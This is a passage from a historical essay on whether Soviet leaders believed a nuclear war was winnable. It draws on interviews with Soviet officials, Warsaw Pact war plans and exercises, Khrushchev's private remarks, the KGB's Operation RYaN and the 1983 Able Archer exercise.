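The same witnesses confirmed much of what the hawks had said about Soviet ambitions. Tsygichko contradicted Brezhnev's denial at Tula. He told Hines that once the country reached parity in the early 1970s, the political leadership set out to get ahead, and that it officially adopted parity as a goal only after 1985. Danilevich agreed that the Soviet Union had sought superiority, "just as the U.S." did. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had overseen missile and nuclear tests, added that it had achieved superiority in the number of launchers, the strength of silos, the range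 of missiles and the size of warheads. He probably overstated the strength of the silos, given the documents that Podvig found. But these men had nothing to gain from admitting that their government had misled the world, so their testimony that it sought superiority is credible.

Hines concluded that the Soviets sought superiority for security and influence, because the informed military leadership did not think it could win a nuclear war in any meaningful sense. Soviet strategists regarded the balance as unstable. They estimated that better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s, and they thought a side that stopped competing would soon fall behind. Hines's conclusion resembles the 1974 dissent by the American military services, which had worried about what Moscow would do with an advantage short of victory.

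The testimony also changes how one should interpret Brezhnev's speeches. Akhromeev and Grigorii Kornienko, a former deputy foreign minister, wrote in a joint memoir, which Hines quotes at length, that Brezhnev did almost no work after a heart attack in 1976. By Kornienko's account, Brezhnev could no longer hold a serious conversation and could speak in public only by reading what his staff had written. If so, his sincerity in 1981 may matter less than that of Ustinov, Gromyko and the KGB's chairman, Iurii Andropov, who dominated security policy by then. The declarations are better evidence of what these three wanted the country and the world to hear than of what Brezhnev believed.

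Danilevich said that doctrine prescribed preemption throughout the 1960s because crews could not ready their missiles before an American attack landed. They needed five or six hours to fuel a missile and two or three more to fit the warhead. Grechko and other veterans also remembered June 1941, when the German army caught Soviet forces unprepared, and Grechko said he did not want to wait to be hit on the head again.

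In July 1969 Brezhnev called 50 or 60 officers, ministers, designers and scientists to a meeting near Yalta to choose between two new missiles, later known in the West as the SS-17 and SS-19. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, argued that the choice was between striking first and being able to strike back, and that only the ability to strike back would deter the Americans. The participants adopted his view as policy but were unwilling to disappoint either designer, so both missiles went into production. Grechko, who opposed the decision, slipped out of the back door of his country house when an official came to collect his signature. He eventually signed, then delayed the work on stronger silos and mobile missiles for years.

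By the mid-1970s crews could launch within about a minute of an order, and the country had begun to build the radars and satellites needed for launch on warning. Launch on warning became the preferred response, and Danilevich said Moscow renounced preemption by 1980. Viktor Surikov, a former deputy head of Mozzhorin's institute, disagreed. He said the General Staff never accepted waiting to be hit and kept planning to fire on either tactical warning, when missiles were in the air, or strategic warning, when the enemy seemed about to launch. Firing on strategic warning is a form of preemption. Akhromeev told Hines and colleagues in February 1991 that preemption had not been technically possible until very recently, and that the decision would have taken so long that the Soviet Union would have been responding to an attack anyway.

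The three accounts are compatible if planners kept preemption as an option but commanders doubted they could carry it out. Fear of losing the ability to retaliate was a reason to keep it. Kalashnikov calculated that after a full American attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles, mostly because the communication links carrying the launch order would fail. The rocket forces' institute estimated 10 percent. Of about 1,400 missiles in silos, that would be 28 or 140. An officer who believed either estimate had a strong motive to fire first, even if he did not expect to win.

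Soviet interest in a disarming strike also continued after the supposed renunciation. General Vladimir Dvorkin, of the rocket forces' institute, said that in the early 1980s Ustinov asked the institute to model an attack on American silos by missiles flying on a low, fast path. The institute found that such an attack would be too inaccurate and unreliable, and advised against planning for it. Ustinov may only have wanted to know whether the attack was feasible, as a defence minister should, but he asked at about the time Brezhnev pledged not to use nuclear weapons first.

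In Europe, preemption seems to have remained part of the General Staff's thinking. General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for Akhromeev, told Hines and colleagues that if Soviet forces detected NATO preparing to launch nuclear weapons, they would have wanted to strike first with their own. He was confident that they would notice NATO fitting warheads to its missiles. He also said that they listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications network and expected to recognise an order to fire. Misreading that signal could have started a nuclear war.

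### Could a nuclear war stay limited?

Soviet officials said in public that their country would respond massively to any nuclear attack on it. In the 1970s, American planners were designing small nuclear strikes that would leave room for bargaining. Those who later carried on Team B's side of the debate wondered whether Moscow was secretly planning such strikes too.

Danilevich said that in the late 1970s the General Staff added a phase of limited nuclear strikes to its picture of a future war and discussed how to respond to a limited American strike. If the Americans fired 20 weapons, Soviet forces might reply with 15 or 30. One package had six missiles for Europe and two for the United States, so that Americans could not treat the exchange as only Europe's war. The officers who drew it up had no idea whether it would work. They expected any limited phase to last a few days at most.

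Very few people knew of this work. Dvorkin and Varfolomei Korobushin, the former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said the rocket forces had never studied or rehearsed such strikes. According to Batenin, Ogarkov opposed the whole idea because NATO would be more tempted to use a few nuclear weapons if it thought Moscow might answer with only a few.

Hines asked Kataev what Brezhnev's inner circle would really have done if three American missiles had hit remote military targets in Siberia. Kataev, who had worked close to these men for eighteen years, first repeated the official line that the response would be massive. When Hines pressed him, he stood up, struggled for some time and said, "I just don't know." The promise of a massive response was thus partly a bluff meant to deter, and even the people who maintained it could not have said how much of it was bluff. But the doubts about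 limiting a war were real, and they made the Soviet position more dangerous, because officers who expected any nuclear war to become total had less reason to hold back their missiles once one began.

### Perimeter

An American strike that killed the leaders in Moscow might leave nobody to order retaliation. Soviet engineers worked on this problem from the 1960s and developed a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand.

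The system had two parts. The first was a set of special command missiles, which stood near the ordinary ones in silos that Kataev said could withstand more than 3,400 psi. Once launched, a command missile would broadcast the order to fire to a group of ordinary missiles below. It carried no bomb. The United States had a similar arrangement. The second part, an automatic trigger, is disputed. In a severe crisis the leaders would unblock the system, and sensors would then launch the command missiles, without any further human decision, if they detected the flash, ground shock, radiation or change in air density from a nuclear explosion.

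The witnesses contradicted one another about whether the trigger ever entered service. Korobushin brought the subject up himself, in anger, and said that the trigger existed and was still working in 1992. Kataev agreed. Surikov, who said he had helped design it, claimed that Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's own advice. Danilevich also said that work had stopped, because the system was too dangerous and unreliable. Hines concluded that the command missiles were very probably in service by the late 1970s but reached no conclusion about the trigger. The National Security Archive cites two Western specialists, Steven Zaloga and Bruce Blair, for the view that it did become operational.

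Even in its most alarming form, Perimeter is poor evidence of a belief in victory, since it was built for use after the leadership had been killed. It would also have reduced the pressure to launch early on a doubtful warning, because leaders who trusted it could wait. Hines suspected that the General Staff also wanted it because they feared the Politburo would freeze in a crisis, and would find it easier to unblock the system than to order a launch.

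Moscow kept the system secret, even though it could not deter an enemy that did not know about it. Hines suggested that announcing it would have exposed a weakness. Officially, Soviet retaliation would be immediate, and revealing a machine built to retaliate after everyone was dead would have implied that retaliation might be delayed.

### "How will we feed the workers?"

Many witnesses said that the arms factories and design bureaus had more influence over missile building than the generals did. The factories and bureaus worked through the Military-Industrial Commission, a state body that coordinated weapons production, and through the Central Committee's defence industry department. American analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union built missiles because its generals asked for them.

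Kataev described a factory director who asked Ustinov to take a few dozen more missiles. When Ustinov asked what he was supposed to do with them, the director replied, "how will we feed the workers?", and Ustinov took them. General Nikolai Kravets of the rocket forces said the country had up to twelve types of intercontinental missile deployed at once, because each designer got his way. Kalashnikov proposed cutting the number to two or three, but Ustinov refused because he feared unemployment. Gareev said that when Ustinov, a lifelong manager of arms production, became defence minister in 1976, the officers felt that "the enemy" had taken them over.

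Americans knew that the Soviet Union had many more missiles than silos, and some concluded that the extra ones were for reloading during a long nuclear war. Efim Liuboshits, an analyst at the rocket forces' institute, wrote in the army newspaper in 1991 that studies from 1979 had found ten times as many missiles in storage as the forces on alert needed. Industry had delivered the surplus without an order from the ministry. Kataev said the stock of some naval missiles was several times what the submarines needed. If these accounts are right, the Soviet Union built the extra missiles largely to keep factories open.

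Marshall wrote in a memo of 22 September 1995 that he was not entirely satisfied with the report and that Hines had left BDM before finishing it. The National Security Archive thinks he mainly doubted how far industry had determined the size of Soviet forces. The Archive does not give his reasons, but the interviews contain some grounds for doubt.

Grechko was defence minister while the leadership planned and began the build-up that alarmed Team B, and he wanted as many missiles as he could get. In 1966 one of the ministry's deputy ministers objected to stronger silos, arguing that the money would buy 72 more launchers. At Yalta, the officers mostly ignored the designers' arguments and compared how many warheads each missile carried. These soldiers wanted larger numbers without any prompting from a factory director. The generals who later blamed the industrialists also had an obvious motive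 to do so, since the arms race had helped to ruin the country. Kataev is more convincing on this point because he came from the industrial side and was describing his own department's faults.

The defense industry's influence explains the duplicate missile types and overflowing warehouses better than it explains why the leadership wanted to get ahead of the United States. Hines himself wrote that both political and military leaders sought security through superiority. Podvig also reported, from Kataev's documents, a planned ceiling on warheads. This suggests that someone above the factories limited what the army deployed, if not what the factories produced.

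### How far to trust the witnesses

The strength of each story depends on who told it and how long afterwards.

| Story | Witness | When he told it | Years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 study finding that nobody could win | Mozzhorin, who presented it | 1993 | 25 |
| 1969 decision near Yalta | Mozzhorin and Illarionov, who both attended | 1993 | 24 |
| Battlefield models of the early 1970s | Tsygichko, who built them; Gareev in part | 1990 to 1993 | About 20 |
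| 1972 exercise | Danilevich, who said he was present | 1992 | 20 |
| 1981 conclusion of the General Staff | Danilevich | 1990 | 9 |
| Perimeter's trigger in service | Korobushin and Kataev; Surikov and Danilevich deny it | 1992 to 1993 | About 15 |

Faulty memory is the least of the problems with these interviews. Few people would forget watching the general secretary tremble, although Danilevich could easily have embellished the story over twenty years. It is harder to allow for what the witnesses wanted to believe about themselves. The state they had served had just collapsed, and they were talking to someone from the side that had won. Most would have preferred to be remembered as sober professionals who had restrained foolish politicians, or at least seen through them. Grechko, who comes out worst in the interviews, had been dead for more than a decade. Igor Illarionov, one of the main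 witnesses against him, had been an aide to his rival Ustinov.

The written record also varies in quality. Hines and colleagues explain that they taped some interviews, but for others had only notes or a summary that the interviewer wrote from memory soon afterwards. Many witnesses disliked tape recorders, particularly in the first two years. A reader of a summary cannot tell whether a key phrase came from the witness or the American interviewer.

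The project relied heavily on Danilevich. His seven interviews fill about a third of the volume, and he is the source for the 1972 exercise, the 1981 conclusion, the doctored models and the Castro story. Hines admired him, called him a collaborator and reported that other Soviet generals considered him perhaps the best authority on the subject. That is a good reason to take his testimony seriously, but all four accounts still come from a single source.

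Hines was not a neutral interviewer either. In the early 1980s he had argued inside the Pentagon that Soviet generals wanted to avoid using nuclear weapons in Europe, and by his own account his superiors had stopped him from explaining this properly to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A decade later Soviet generals told him that he had been right. He also checked what he heard against his own experience, which would tend to favour answers he already found plausible. But he printed the interviews so that others could disagree with him, reported much that supported the hawks, and took comments on his drafts from Pipes.

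The officials' testimony is most trustworthy where witnesses with different loyalties agreed, or where someone admitted what he might have preferred to hide. The testimony about the drive for superiority meets both conditions. Dvorkin, Illarionov and Kravets each said that Soviet silos of the 1960s could withstand only about 28 psi, which nearly matches the figure in Podvig's account. The General Staff Academy's lectures of 1973 to 1975, which were not written for American historians, support the testimony about preemption. They ruled it out for intercontinental missiles but left it open in Europe.

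### Musgrove and Stockholm

Two later meetings let other people question Soviet veterans. In May 1994 American and Russian policymakers and scholars discussed the failure of SALT II at Musgrove Plantation in Georgia. In April 2006 retired officers from both alliances met in Stockholm to compare their plans for a European war.

According to the National Security Archive, Soviet participants at both meetings said that a first strike had never been part of their doctrine and that their models always assumed NATO would strike first. Dvorkin had told Hines the same about his institute's models. Their agreement proves less than it seems to, because Soviet ideology did not allow an officer to model a war his own side had started, and NATO's exercises also had the other side attack.

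The Musgrove witnesses added that Kosygin was so opposed to preemption that he "very categorically prohibited" even discussing it. Danilevich had described preemption as doctrine in the 1960s, when Kosygin was already prime minister. Both accounts could be true, judging by Illarionov's testimony that official policy forbade starting a nuclear war but Grechko leaned towards a first strike anyway. A prime minister could ban discussion of preemption in the Kremlin while the rocket forces, whose missiles were useless in any other role, kept preparing for it.

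Participants at Musgrove also gave a simpler reason for the heavy land-based missiles that Paul Nitze and others had found threatening. They said Moscow understood the American argument that such missiles were destabilising, but kept building them because they were cheaper than submarines and Soviet geography made submarines hard to deploy.

Participants at the Stockholm meeting again discussed the effects of nuclear weapons. They said Soviet officers had ignored environmental effects before the 1970s, and then began to expect drastic changes in the climate. Tsygichko, one of the speakers, had given the same account for fifteen years, which counts in his favour, but repeating it does not corroborate it. The veterans at both conferences also spoke in front of former colleagues, which Hines had tried to avoid.

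Documents could settle more of this than further interviews could. Hines repeatedly tried and failed to get access to the archives of the Central Committee and the Defence Ministry. In 1995 almost everything in them from after 1963 was still closed.

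## War plans, exercises and leadership papers

Most Soviet General Staff plans are still secret, but historians have read many of the plans that Moscow's former allies kept. Czechoslovak and Polish officers drew up their war plans on Soviet instructions, so the copies in Prague and Warsaw show part of what the General Staff wanted. These plans were meant for use in a war, which gives them an advantage as evidence over what retired officers later told an American interviewer. They show much less about whether the Politburo expected to win. Party records are better for that, and some from Khrushchev's years in power are now open.

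### Which archives opened

By 2005 scholars had gathered papers from all eight original members of the Warsaw Pact. That May the National Security Archive (2005) announced *A Cardboard Castle?*, a volume of 193 of them that includes minutes of leaders' meetings and East German intelligence reports. Later that year Poland's defence minister, Radosław Sikorski, released another 1,700 papers.

The surviving papers are an uneven sample. *The Vistula Programme* (2018), by Jarosław Pałka, describes three depots that the Polish army built in the late 1960s for Soviet nuclear warheads. After Soviet troops took over the depots, the Polish General Staff ordered its officers, only by word of mouth, to destroy most of the documents, and Pałka had three files to work from. Czechoslovak and Polish officers also planned only for their own sectors of Europe, so their archives cannot show how Moscow meant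 to use the intercontinental missiles that worried Americans most.

The CIA obtained some papers of this kind during the Cold War. It released more than 1,000 documents, many from secret sources, in a study of its own work on the Warsaw Pact. *Warsaw Pact Training Exercise* (1978), for instance, is the CIA's translation of a top-secret Russian scenario sent to the Polish General Staff that April. Ryszard Kukliński, a Polish staff colonel, passed on information about a 1970 exercise, according to the website *Documents and materials*.

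As early as June 1968, a CIA memorandum outlined the Warsaw Pact's plan for Central Europe. Forces already in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland would open the offensive, and Soviet armies from the western USSR would then take over. Few people arguing about Soviet intentions could use such material. To protect their agents, CIA analysts rarely acknowledged a secret source or discussed its reliability, except in papers that might go to only a handful of readers.

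### The Czechoslovak plan of 1964

In February 2000 Petr Luňák found a complete war plan in the military archive in Prague. He published it in *Planning for Nuclear War* as the first plan from the era of NATO and the Warsaw Pact to emerge from either side's archives. The plan, dated 11 October 1964, assigns tasks to the Czechoslovak Front, "front" being the Soviet term for a group of armies. Accounts differ on who wrote it, but in both it was the plan Moscow wanted. The Parallel History Project's *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe Published* (2000) attributes it to the Soviet General Staff. Václav Vitanovský, the Czechoslovak chief of operations who signed it, recalled that his staff wrote it from Moscow's directives and took it back to Moscow, where Soviet officers approved it or changed it on the spot.

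The planners expected NATO to begin with surprise nuclear strikes on Czechoslovakia's political and economic centres, airfields and troops, and then to advance with up to twelve divisions. The front was to deploy on "special instructions" from the Pact's supreme commander, then Marshal Grechko, and to start advancing "immediately after the nuclear strike", by which the planners apparently meant their own side's. Because the orders did not tell the front to wait for NATO's strikes, they would have served for retaliation, preemption or an unprovoked attack.

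The front would have 131 nuclear weapons, 96 of them missiles and 35 bombs. It would use 41 in the first strike and 78 in later stages, and keep 12 in reserve. The targets were the American Seventh Army, a West German corps, and their headquarters, nuclear rocket units and air defences. The planners did not list cities, but the strikes would have reached as far as Würzburg, across a populous part of southern Germany.

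By the seventh or eighth day the troops were to hold a line between Langres and Besançon in eastern France, and then push on towards Lyon. The line is about 500 kilometres from the Czechoslovak border, so reaching it on time meant advancing more than 60 kilometres a day. A Czechoslovak military paper of about June 1963, quoted by the National Security Archive, expected a similar pace, with an average of 50 to 60 kilometres a day and sometimes 100.

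The Czechoslovak Front was supposed to fire nearly a third of its allotted nuclear weapons at the outset and keep moving. The planners also meant to repair the railway to Nuremberg and lay a fuel pipeline to Karlsruhe, through the area they would just have attacked with those weapons. Tsygichko's models later suggested that even light nuclear use would halt all operations for two days.

The planners gave no figure for the dead, military or civilian, on either side. Only the medical arrangements hint at the losses they expected. The front was to set up beds for 10,000 to 12,000 sick and wounded in the first two days, and by the end of the operation the beds were to cover 18 percent of its "hospital losses". If the number of beds had stayed the same, there would have been roughly 55,000 to 67,000 sick and wounded, more than four in five of them without a bed. The planners evidently expected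 very heavy casualties but did not let them affect the timetable.

The 1964 plan's assumption that NATO would attack by surprise fits badly with the supply arrangements. Czechoslovakia did not agree to store Soviet warheads until December 1965, and storage became feasible only after the Soviet invasion of 1968. Under the plan, Soviet teams would have had to deliver the warheads for the front's missiles to two points in Czechoslovakia. Soviet leaders could have sent the warheads ahead if they had chosen when to start the war, but if NATO had surprised them, the teams would have had to cross a country under nuclear attack. The planners may have counted on a period of warning, or they may not have worked the problem through.

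According to contemporary accounts cited by Luňák, Soviet leaders also feared that the Czechoslovaks could not carry out their tasks, and gave them less territory to take.

### Seven Days to the River Rhine

In late 2005 Sikorski showed reporters a map from a 1979 exercise called Seven Days to the River Rhine. According to a Guardian report that Dawn reprinted, the exercise assumed a NATO attack. Red mushroom clouds on the map marked the Warsaw Pact's nuclear strikes on West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Denmark, and blue ones marked the strikes it expected from NATO. The Pact's armies were to reach the Franco-German border within a week.

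This time the targets included cities. The report lists Bonn, Hamburg, Frankfurt, Cologne, Stuttgart, Munich and Brussels under red clouds, and Warsaw and Prague under blue ones. It gives no total for the strikes, but Design Museum Den Bosch's *Mapping Modernity* counts five bombs on the Netherlands.

The map shows no strikes on Britain or France, NATO's two European nuclear powers. The New York Sun's *World War III Seen Through Soviet Eyes* noted that it shows NATO's nuclear bombers taking off from bases in eastern England. A plan to disarm NATO would have included strikes on those bases. Other Soviet forces may have been assigned to attack them, or the organisers may have left them out because the exercise was about reaching the Rhine. Either way, the map, which its Polish caption describes as an annex to a scenario, is not a complete plan for a European war.

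The best-known figure for losses is 2 million dead Polish civilians. The Guardian report attributes it to the exercise, while The Washington Times (2005) attributes it to Sikorski. If staff officers calculated it in 1979, they knew they were rehearsing a catastrophe for Poland, but they may never have estimated Polish deaths if the figure came from Sikorski's ministry in 2005. The Washington Times (2006) reported that Polish analysts, after a first look at the files, concluded that NATO's retaliation would have wiped out Warsaw and 40 other Polish cities and towns. Neither figure covers Germans or Soviet citizens.

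A Polish directive for an exercise held from 6 to 13 June 1979 has a similar outline, though it may belong to a different exercise. In the summary accompanying the Wilson Center's *Operational Directive from a Military Exercise* (2011), NATO attacks East Germany with conventional weapons. The Pact defends it, then advances along the West German coast to the Dutch and French borders.

### First strike or preemption

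When the National Security Archive announced its 2005 volume, it claimed that the Warsaw Pact had a long-standing strategy to attack Western Europe and to use nuclear weapons first. Sikorski took much the same view of the 1979 map, describing a "'counter' attack" in which the Pact would defend itself "by going all the way to the Atlantic". Commander Waldemar Wojcik, a Polish officer, told reporters that the exercise assumed a NATO attack, and that in 2001 the Pentagon had shown him maps that were "the mirror image of this".

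Much of this dispute is about words. The same announcement added that the aim was apparently to preempt NATO "aggression", which is different from planning an unprovoked first strike and matches what General Batenin told the BDM interviewers. Before launching a massive strike, the Pact required three sources to confirm that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons, according to some accounts that Luňák cites.

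The evidence for preemption is strong, and some of it comes from the top of the Soviet General Staff. The National Security Archive bases its claim on Marshal Ogarkov's analysis of a 1977 exercise and a Soviet statement to the allied chiefs of staff in June 1978. Ogarkov could have reconciled preemption with his published 1979 assurance of no first use only if he counted NATO's preparations as the first move.

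The scripts were more realistic about NATO than they may look. In March 1975 the Pact held an exercise called Soyuz-75. In the Wilson Center's *Task for the Operational Command Staff Exercise Soyuz-75 for the 4th Army*, the "Westerners" start the war, fail with conventional weapons, retreat 15 to 70 kilometres into West Germany and decide to go nuclear. Two days into the war they begin launching 207 nuclear strikes, according to the Wilson Center's *Military Exercise Soyuz-75 Operational Directive No. 2 of the Maritime Front*. Turning to nuclear weapons after conventional ones failed was close to NATO's real policy.

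This created a danger whichever side was the aggressor. The better the Pact's conventional offensive went, the more reason its commanders would have had to expect a NATO nuclear strike and to fire first. Avoiding nuclear war would then have depended on how well they judged NATO's intentions, and they judged them badly. Pact spies had extensive access to secret Western plans that the National Security Archive calls unequivocally defensive, but Pact officers still read them as preparations for an attack.

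### What a script can show

An exercise script can reflect what its writers believe, what they plan to do, or only what their troops need to practise. Historians can check whether Czechoslovak exercises reflected plans, because they have both the exercises and the 1964 war plan. In the late 1950s the exercises ended around the tenth day, no further west than Nuremberg and Ingolstadt. In March 1961 the troops were supposed to reach Dijon and Lyon in six or seven days, and that December they were supposed to reach the line from Besançon to Belfort in seven. The 1964 plan had nearly the same goals and schedule. Luňák warns that exercises did not mirror plans exactly, but in this case they were a good guide to where the army meant to go and how fast.

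*The Third World War as Envisaged by Polish Generals* (Pałka, 2017) describes an exercise in the autumn of 1961 in which Polish officers, under Soviet supervision, rehearsed taking Denmark and the northern parts of Germany and the Netherlands. Poland's operational plans, which followed the Soviet ones, were exclusively offensive from the 1960s to the mid-1980s and did not provide for defence until 1986.

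Exercise scripts are much weaker evidence of who would have started a war, because Soviet ideology allowed only the West to be the aggressor. They are even weaker evidence of whether anyone expected to win, because the army had to survive in the script for its units to train. Engineers could not have practised bridging the Rhine, for example, if a realistic script had wiped out the army on the second day.

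Some participants in these exercises plainly did not believe in them. The volume announced in 2005 includes East European complaints about the futility of planning for nuclear war. The Polish army went on rehearsing the advance even after one Polish leader said nobody should imagine that in such a war "one could enjoy a cup of coffee in Paris in five or six days".

Spending is better evidence that Moscow took the plans seriously. In February 1965 Soviet and Polish troops tested whether warheads could reach Polish units from the Soviet Union by ship, train and aircraft. They found that the shipments took too long and were easy targets. Moscow then decided to store the warheads in Poland, in three depots that cost the Poles nearly 178 million zlotys. Soviet soldiers guarded the depots, and at first only twelve senior Polish officers knew what they were for. Moscow clearly wanted its allies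 to be able to use nuclear weapons at short notice, whether to preempt an attack or to retaliate.

### What Khrushchev said in private

According to the National Security Archive, Soviet political leaders gave their officers wide freedom to design the Warsaw Pact's war plans but reserved the decision to carry them out for themselves. In *MAD, not Marx* (2018), the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko used Party records to study how Nikita Khrushchev thought about that decision.

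In 1953 an American magazine published an article called "How Hellish is the H-bomb?". Soviet officials classified it top secret and sent it to 23 leaders. The following March the prime minister, Georgii Malenkov, said publicly that a nuclear war could destroy world civilisation. Khrushchev soon received a paper by the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet bomb project. Kurchatov predicted "the annihilation of the warring states" and told Khrushchev that even this was an understatement.

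Khrushchev nevertheless used Malenkov's remark against him. At a Party meeting in January 1955, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the remark as "demobilizing", and the audience laughed at the idea that war might end civilisation instead of capitalism. Some of the leaders who punished Malenkov had good reason to think he was right. A foreigner who followed only the public quarrel would have concluded that Moscow expected socialism to survive a nuclear war.

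The tone changed after the Soviet Union tested its first full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. That July, the leaders had removed from a diplomatic memorandum a statement that nuclear war would devastate their own country too. In December the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, left a similar passage in a draft on a peace treaty with the United States. Both texts were meant for foreigners, so the change might have been tactical. But in January 1956 Marshal Voroshilov, the head of state, told Iranian visitors that "we'll all die", and Khrushchev, who was present, did not contradict him.

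In December 1959 Khrushchev proposed to the Presidium cutting the army by 1 to 1.5 million men, arguing that nuclear weapons could deter any attack. This is stronger evidence of his views than his remarks to visitors, since the cuts meant giving up real military strength. He had about a dozen intercontinental missiles at the time, and his General Staff told him it would take 300 to destroy the United States completely. Khrushchev thought that even one nuclear explosion in an American city would be too many for President Eisenhower. His number was so much lower because he was considering what would deter an attack, while the General Staff was calculating how to destroy an enemy.

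Khrushchev dreaded nuclear war but took risks anyway, because he expected the other side to dread it too. When he demanded in 1958 that Western troops leave Berlin, he put the chance of a general war at about 5 percent and went ahead. Taking a 5 percent risk three times carries a 14 percent chance of at least one war.

Khrushchev retreated when the danger seemed real. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, he told the Presidium, "It is not to our benefit to fight." Five days later he told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, that "with a first strike one cannot today knock the opponent out of the fight". He had just given in to Kennedy and had a reason to make fighting sound hopeless, but the remark is consistent with what he had said and done before.

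Less than two years later, Novotný approved the plan that gave his army 131 nuclear weapons and about a week to reach eastern France. Khrushchev was still in power, but he lost it three days after the date on the plan. He had told Novotný that a first strike would fail because the enemy could always strike back. The planners assumed that the enemy would strike, but they left out what those strikes would do to Czechoslovakia. Neither leader seems to have made the officers reconcile the plan with Khrushchev's warning.

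Craig and Radchenko argue that historians should judge leaders by what they do when nuclear war becomes possible, not by what their armed forces plan. On that test, Khrushchev did not think a nuclear war could be won. But in both Berlin and Cuba he had a way out that left his country intact, whereas the war plans assumed that NATO was about to attack or already had. His behaviour in 1962 is therefore poor evidence of what he would have done if Grechko had told him that American missiles would be launched within the hour.

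### Hoping for a way out

The evidence on Khrushchev also does not refute Team B, which thought the traditional view of war had prevailed only after his fall. Caroline Milne's Princeton doctoral dissertation, *Hope Springs Eternal* (2017), covers the later years as well. She asked whether each superpower's leaders thought mutual vulnerability was inescapable, meaning that a nuclear war would always do extraordinary damage to both sides.

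She found that both governments tended to reject this idea. The technical basis for a lasting balance existed by the early to mid-1960s, but neither government reached a clear and constant consensus that the balance would last. Both kept trying to escape it by building more weapons or changing strategy.

Milne's finding is compatible with Craig and Radchenko's, because a leader appalled by his country's vulnerability can respond by spending heavily to end it. The 1972 exercise frightened Brezhnev, for instance, and he kept paying for new missiles. Her finding also weakens Pipes's contrast between Americans who accepted mutual assured destruction and Soviets who did not. But Milne notes that Soviet calculations of the effects of nuclear war are still largely closed to researchers, so the Soviet half of her comparison rests on less evidence than the American half.

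## Soviet fear of attack in the early 1980s

In his exchange with Edward Killham, Pipes had asked what Soviet leaders had to fear. Whether they were afraid bears on whether they expected to win, because leaders who thought their country would come out of a nuclear war ahead had little reason to dread an American first strike. However, a government that expected to win if it fired first and to be ruined if it fired second could believe in victory and still fear a surprise attack.

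Frightened leaders could still have been dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Soviet leader expects 100 million of his citizens to die if the Americans strike first, 60 million if he does, and none if nobody strikes. If he thinks an American attack is 50 percent likely, waiting means 50 million deaths on average, so he should wait. If he thinks an attack is more than 60 percent likely, striking first means fewer deaths on average, though he would call either outcome a catastrophe. If new American missiles raised the expected deaths from an American first strike to 120 million, he would have reason to strike first whenever he thought an attack was more than 50 percent likely.

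### Operation RYaN

Andropov gave a secret speech to KGB officers on 25 March 1981, a month after Brezhnev told the Party Congress that expecting to win a nuclear war was madness. The National Security Archive (2018) published the text from the Ukrainian KGB's archive. Andropov said he believed international tension was more acute than at any time since the Second World War. He told the foreign intelligence service "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", above all preparations for a nuclear strike. In May he repeated the order with Brezhnev present.

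Team B had trusted what Soviet leaders told internal audiences, and by that standard Andropov was sincerely worried. But as the head of an intelligence service, he also had an interest in stressing threats. In July he told the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He said he thought it wanted enough superiority to "checkmate" Moscow without fighting, then added, "Maybe I am wrong." The American military services had attributed much the same plan to Moscow in their 1974 dissent.

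The KGB called its effort to detect preparations for a nuclear attack RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 it sent station chiefs abroad a list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. The chiefs were to find out where Western leaders would take shelter, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020), describes other proposed indicators, including unusually full car parks in Washington, officials abruptly leaving dinners, museums evacuating their collections and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers.

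According to the directive, RYaN was meant to give Moscow more warning time "to take retaliatory measures". The National Security Archive interprets this as preparation for a preemptive strike. That is plausible, since a strike launched before any American missile would be preemptive even if Moscow called it retaliation. But Moscow could also have used the extra time to move its leaders into bunkers and ready its missiles.

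A long list of weak indicators will produce false alarms. The final list, which the KGB and its allies completed only in 1986, had 292 indicators. If each had a 1 percent chance of appearing for innocent reasons in any given week, independently of the others, at least one would appear in about 95 percent of weeks. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, KGB stations also had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. Moscow could then mistake these reports for evidence of a planned attack, even though its own questions had prompted them.

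Miles argues that in 1983 RYaN was still a research project. Scientists at a KGB institute were trying to program a computer to weigh the indicators. That October, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". But documents published by the National Security Archive show that he also told them that month that some officers abroad already had to report every two weeks. Spies were looking for signs of war while the computer system was unfinished. Miles is probably right that nobody in Moscow would have ordered a strike on the basis of RYaN alone.

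### The exercise and the alert

Andropov succeeded Brezhnev in November 1982, and relations with Washington worsened over the following year. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. NATO was about to deploy the Pershing II, a missile Andropov believed could reach Soviet territory from West Germany in about six minutes.

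NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise for headquarters staff, in early November. In its script, Soviet troops invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons. NATO replied with nuclear strikes on East European cities and then, when the advance continued, with an all-out attack. The exercise differed from earlier ones, according to a British report of March 1984 quoted in *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (National Security Archive, 2025). NATO had changed its procedures and message formats for switching to nuclear weapons. Its staff also sent messages moving imaginary forces step by step from normal readiness to general alert, whereas in earlier exercises the forces had started on alert. These changes would have made the exercise sound more like NATO actually going to war to a Soviet listener.

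The best account of the Soviet response is *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989), a letter Leonard Perroots wrote as he retired from running the Pentagon's intelligence agency. In 1983 he had been intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe. American eavesdroppers found that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on alert on the evening of 2 November. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and keep it ready to attack within 30 minutes. If the order applied to every regiment, at least 108 aircraft would have been involved. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of a weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts concluded that the squadron was probably loading real weapons in a combination it had never carried before.

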